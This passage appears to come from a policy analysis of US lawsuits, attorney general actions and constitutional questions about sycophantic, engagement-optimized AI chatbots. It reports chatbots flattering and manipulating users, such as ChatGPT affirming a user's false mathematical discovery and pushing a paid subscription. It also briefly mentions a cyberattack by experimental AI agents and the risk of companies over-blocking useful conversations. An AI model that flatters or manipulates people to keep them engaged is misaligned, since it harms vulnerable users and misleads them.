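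A company could fill a reward report with vague statements, just as it can with a risk assessment, so the report is most useful if an auditor checks it against the training system. The full report could stay confidential even if a law also required a shorter public disclosure. California could strengthen its audits considerably by requiring operators to keep a reward report for every release and by letting auditors run the reward model.

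## Enforcement and constitutional challenges

An auditor under Adam's Law may never see records of what a company rewarded its chatbot for, but a court can order the company to hand them over in a lawsuit. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs are already suing chatbot companies under consumer protection and product liability laws much older than chatbots. These laws don't mention training objectives, but an objective matters when it helps prove something they do cover, such as a false promise of safety.

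| Claim | What the plaintiff generally has to show | How the training objective could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The company misled consumers about something important to them | Staff knew that training on user approval had made a model riskier, while the company advertised it as safe |
| Unfairness | The practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh | Users can't see or change the reward |
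| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer one was feasible | The company had a version that flattered less and released another |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk and didn't warn users adequately | Testers had raised concerns before launch |
| Children's privacy | The company collected or used children's data without the consent the law requires | Children's chats or ratings entered training |

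Most of these claims don't require proof that the company intended its chatbot to flatter users, so they are easier to use against sycophancy than a law that depends on the company's purpose.

### Warnings and investigations

In a December 9 letter to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Replika, 42 attorneys general (2025) said that sycophantic outputs might already violate state law. They called such outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that impair people's ability to make their own choices. Citing OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o, they also wrote that training a model too heavily on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make it more sycophantic in ways its developer did not intend.

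In the letter, the attorneys general made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. They wanted companies to write policies on sycophancy, train the people who rate answers, test models before release and recall any model whose dangerous outputs they could not stop. They also wanted companies to separate "revenue optimization" from safety decisions and to judge managers on safety as well as growth. After an incident, a company would have to publish the specific changes it made to its training data and fine-tuning.

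A recall is practical for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, as OpenAI showed when it restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The letter also defined "delusional" output as anything false or likely to mislead, which is broad enough to cover every factual mistake. The demands have no legal force, but a plaintiff could cite the letter as evidence that a company knew of the risk.

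In June 2026 the same coalition subpoenaed OpenAI. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the states demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged and on sycophancy, advertising and health data. OpenAI said it was cooperating. This subpoena is the official demand most likely to reveal reward weights and launch metrics, although investigators usually keep such records confidential unless they sue.

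The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began with an industry study. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The FTC can order such studies without suspecting that a company has broken the law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These reports don't mention reward signals, so the investigation may not cover training objectives.

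### The states' suits

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's 2026 case against Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the product's human-like design and weak safeguards harmed minors.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which makes the most direct claims about engagement, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to affirm users and prolong conversations because longer use produces training data and sells subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that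 ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

The logs show how one conversation went wrong, but not why OpenAI trained the model that way. Florida's attorney general had also signed the December letter, which described this kind of sycophancy as unintended. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI wanted more use and got flattery as a side effect. Florida would need internal records to prove that OpenAI wanted the flattery too. Not all of its claims require that proof, since the ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

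On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated the suits and share counsel. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and secondarily that it used children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement. Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

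Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer fraud law, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. Separate suits give the states several chances to win but could produce conflicting orders about a single model. The states want courts to make OpenAI change ChatGPT and pay penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

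OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average is weak evidence of how much time the heaviest users spend. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

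The eight suits are at an early stage, and the courts have not yet tested the allegations. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, concerns a cyberattack by the company's experimental agents rather than engagement.

### Private suits

The best-known private case against a companion company is Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google, filed in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that Character.AI's design had made him dependent on its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

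Character.AI's bankruptcy makes further cases harder. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses private suits against the company, and the plaintiffs then compete with other creditors for its remaining assets. A state can usually continue a case to enforce its consumer protection law, but it can't simply collect a money judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. The technology may therefore remain in use after the company is gone.

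Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company had built GPT-4o to encourage psychological dependence. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). OpenAI's post-mortem on the April 2025 update partly supports the plaintiffs because it describes testers' doubts. But the suits are about the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, so the plaintiffs need evidence from that period too.

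Bernard and Hendrix report that California's courts have grouped many of the ChatGPT cases into one coordinated proceeding. Lawyers filed four more on October 14, 2026, and expect those to join it. Coordination lets plaintiffs share evidence, which matters when one company holds all the key documents.

### What the social media trials contributed

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Plaintiffs in the social media cases therefore based their claims on features the companies had built, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their services since childhood. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial and resolved nearly every state's claims. Levy notes that the safety measures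 Meta accepted did not bind its competitors, which is a weakness of regulating through lawsuits.

Internal documents helped plaintiffs show what the companies were trying to achieve. Jurors in Los Angeles saw emails and presentations in which Meta set targets for the time people spent on its apps. Documents from Kentucky's suit against TikTok showed that the company had judged its 60-minute limit for teenagers partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. Without such records, a company can describe a feature as a convenience or a safety tool, and outsiders can only guess how the company measured the feature's success.

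Chatbot plaintiffs are looking for similar records. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". These documents are unusually direct evidence of an engagement goal. A reward specification would often be harder to interpret, since a score labeled "satisfaction" can be based on predicted return visits.

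Another weakness in the comparison with social media is that plaintiffs can separate a feed's autoplay from the video that plays, whereas a chatbot's flattering answer is both the content and the result of the design. Companies may therefore lose Section 230's protection, but they have a stronger argument that a plaintiff is attacking speech.

### Penalties and orders

Civil penalties are most useful when a law clearly defines a violation, because a court has to count the violations. Private damages compensate people for injuries, but plaintiffs must prove that the chatbot helped cause the injury, which is difficult if the injured person was already in distress. SB 243, as signed in 2025, avoids part of this problem by letting anyone injured by a violation recover at least $1,000 per violation.

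S9051B lets New York's attorney general enforce the law but does not create a right for users to sue. The attorney general can seek penalties and damages, and can ask a court to make a company stop the prohibited practice or give up its profits. The final text also voids contract terms that waive liability and makes affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

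The most unusual remedy is the "destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data". The FTC has obtained similar orders in settlements, such as the one in 2022 in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without parental consent. That settlement concerned a children's weight-loss app rather than a general model used by hundreds of millions of people.

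If a chatbot uses prohibited flattery to keep a 13-year-old talking and the company trains on the conversation, the attorney general could argue that the company obtained the data through a violation. What the company would have to destroy depends on where the data went and how a court interprets "algorithm".

| Where the child's data went | What an order might cover | How the company could recover |
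|---|---|---|
| Stored memory only | The stored text | Delete it and keep the model |
| A reward model | The reward model and, on a broad reading, any chatbot trained with it | Refit the reward model without the data and repeat the last stage of training |
| Fine-tuning examples | The fine-tuned chatbot | Return to an earlier saved version and retrain |
| The text used to train the base model | The base model and everything built on it | Start again, at enormous cost |

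On the broadest reading, a company could have to delete a model trained on trillions of words because of a few thousand conversations. A court would probably hesitate to order that, especially if the data had made no measurable difference and many businesses relied on the model. It could instead order the company to remove the data and repeat only the affected stage of training. A company might also offer "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data without full retraining, but it would have trouble proving that none of that influence remained.

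Even a narrow order would give companies a strong reason to record where their training data came from, save earlier versions and keep children's chats out of training. Florida alleges that ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI train on users' conversations, so this is a practical concern for large developers. But the remedy depends on how a company got its data, not on what it trained the model to do. It would not apply to a chatbot trained to flatter users if the training used ratings lawfully collected from adults. To change that chatbot's objective, a court would have to order a change to the reward itself.

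### Whose speech a chatbot's output is

Companies can challenge these laws and orders on First Amendment free-speech grounds. The rulings on addictive feeds give both sides some support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts under its own content standards, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025, the federal appeals court covering California refused to block the core of that state's addictive-feed law, holding that the trade group NetChoice had not shown that personalized feeds are generally expressive. It blocked a rule on displaying like counts to minors, and a lower court had earlier blocked the law's limits on notifications.

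A chatbot's output could count as the company's speech, because the company trained the model and chose its character. Alternatively, the law could protect the output because users have a right to receive information, whether or not a person wrote it. In the Garcia case, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. She found that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she let Character.AI rely on its users' First Amendment rights. She also allowed product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not ideas expressed in it. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and because the case settled, no appeal court will review it.

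In the same month, a Georgia court took a different approach, applying ordinary defamation law, including its free speech protections, without deciding whether a machine can speak. The radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the claim as fact. The prominent warnings that the attorneys general want could therefore also help companies defend themselves.

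A company's free-speech defence may depend on how it trains its chatbot. A developer that writes detailed principles for a model and trains it to follow them resembles an editor, but one that rewards whatever users like has less reason to call the output its own message. *Moody* left open a similar question, whether a feed that simply follows users' behaviour is expressive. Optimizing for user approval could therefore weaken the company's defence, although users would keep their own right to receive the answers.

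xAI has made the opposite argument about training. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over the state's general AI law, claiming among other things that the law would violate the First Amendment by requiring changes to how it trains its chatbot, Grok, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments*. If courts decided that choosing a training objective is itself speech, every limit on objectives would be open to the same challenge. The better view is that it depends on the objective. Training a model to defend a political position looks expressive, while training it to raise 28-day retention looks like an ordinary business decision.

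### How three kinds of rule might fare

Courts judge a law more strictly the more closely it targets what someone says. The table lists the main arguments about three kinds of rule, and its last column is a prediction.

| Rule | Argument for the state | Argument for the company | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose reward signals and weights | States may require factual, uncontroversial information about a product | The figures are trade secrets, or the state is making the company criticize itself | Good if the disclosure is factual |
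| Limit features such as session length, notifications and memory | The rule applies whatever the chatbot says | It restricts lawful conversation and children's access to information | Fair, depending on the evidence |
| Ban flattery of minors | The rule targets a manipulative product, not an idea | It permits criticism and prohibits praise, so it depends on content | Weakest |

The wording of a disclosure requirement matters a great deal because companies can object to being forced to state opinions. "Predicted ratings have 10% of the weight" is a fact, while "this chatbot encourages dependence" is a judgement that a company may dispute. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess and report whether their online services might expose children to harmful content, because it forced them to give opinions on a contested subject. Companies could use that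 ruling against the risk assessments in Adam's Law. California could reply that its new assessments concern how a product behaves, not what other people post on it.

To defend a feature limit that ignores content, a state generally has to show that the limit serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A one-hour session limit protects sleep and schoolwork, but it also interrupts a child who is studying for an exam. The evidence that default limits change behaviour is weak, which could hurt the state's case. An exception for schoolwork might make the rule fairer but less content-neutral, since someone would have to examine the conversation to apply it.

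A flattery ban would probably face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and a narrow rule. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and said states cannot freely create new categories of speech to keep from children. Praise is much less obviously harmful than violence. New York could answer that an AI product, unlike a game, can be adapted to a child's particular weaknesses, and that the state is regulating a commercial product's conduct. That argument is stronger for a companion trained to increase retention than for a tutor that overpraises an essay. The clause's vagueness would also make it harder to defend.

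A case based on deception avoids much of this difficulty, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it wasn't, a state could penalize that claim without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are speech. This helps explain why the eight states' main charge is about safety promises and why they cite sycophancy only as evidence of manipulation.

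### Federal preemption and a duty of care

State laws also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to fight state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to preempt, or override, many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so preemption depends on Congress or the courts. The proposal excluded state child safety rules from preemption. That exception could preserve most of S9051B and Adam's Law, but it would not necessarily protect rules for adults.

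The Justice Department has since joined the dispute over Colorado's general AI law. Congress has been less receptive. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said in October 2026 that members of Congress had introduced more than 150 bills on AI and that most had not even received a committee vote. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

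Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care instead. Developers and the companies that deploy chatbots would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. The group notes that no federal law specifically requires these tests, and argues that voluntary commitments are too easy to abandon. Some states have already moved toward a duty of care for online services, and the attorneys general cited Vermont's duty to children in their letter.

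Negligence law already requires reasonable care in many situations, but a plaintiff usually has to wait for an injury and then persuade a court that the company owed a duty. A statute would establish that duty in advance and could let a regulator act before an injury occurs. It could also cover training objectives without listing them, since a company that rewarded a model for keeping children online would have to show that it had considered the foreseeable effects.

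Because the duty is flexible, a company can't easily tell how much testing is enough, and it may block useful conversations to be safe, as Ambrose warns. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying which harms count and protecting companies that follow an approved testing standard. It would also have to decide whether the duty sets a minimum that states can exceed or replaces their laws. If it replaced them, a weak federal duty could leave children with less protection than New York and California now provide.
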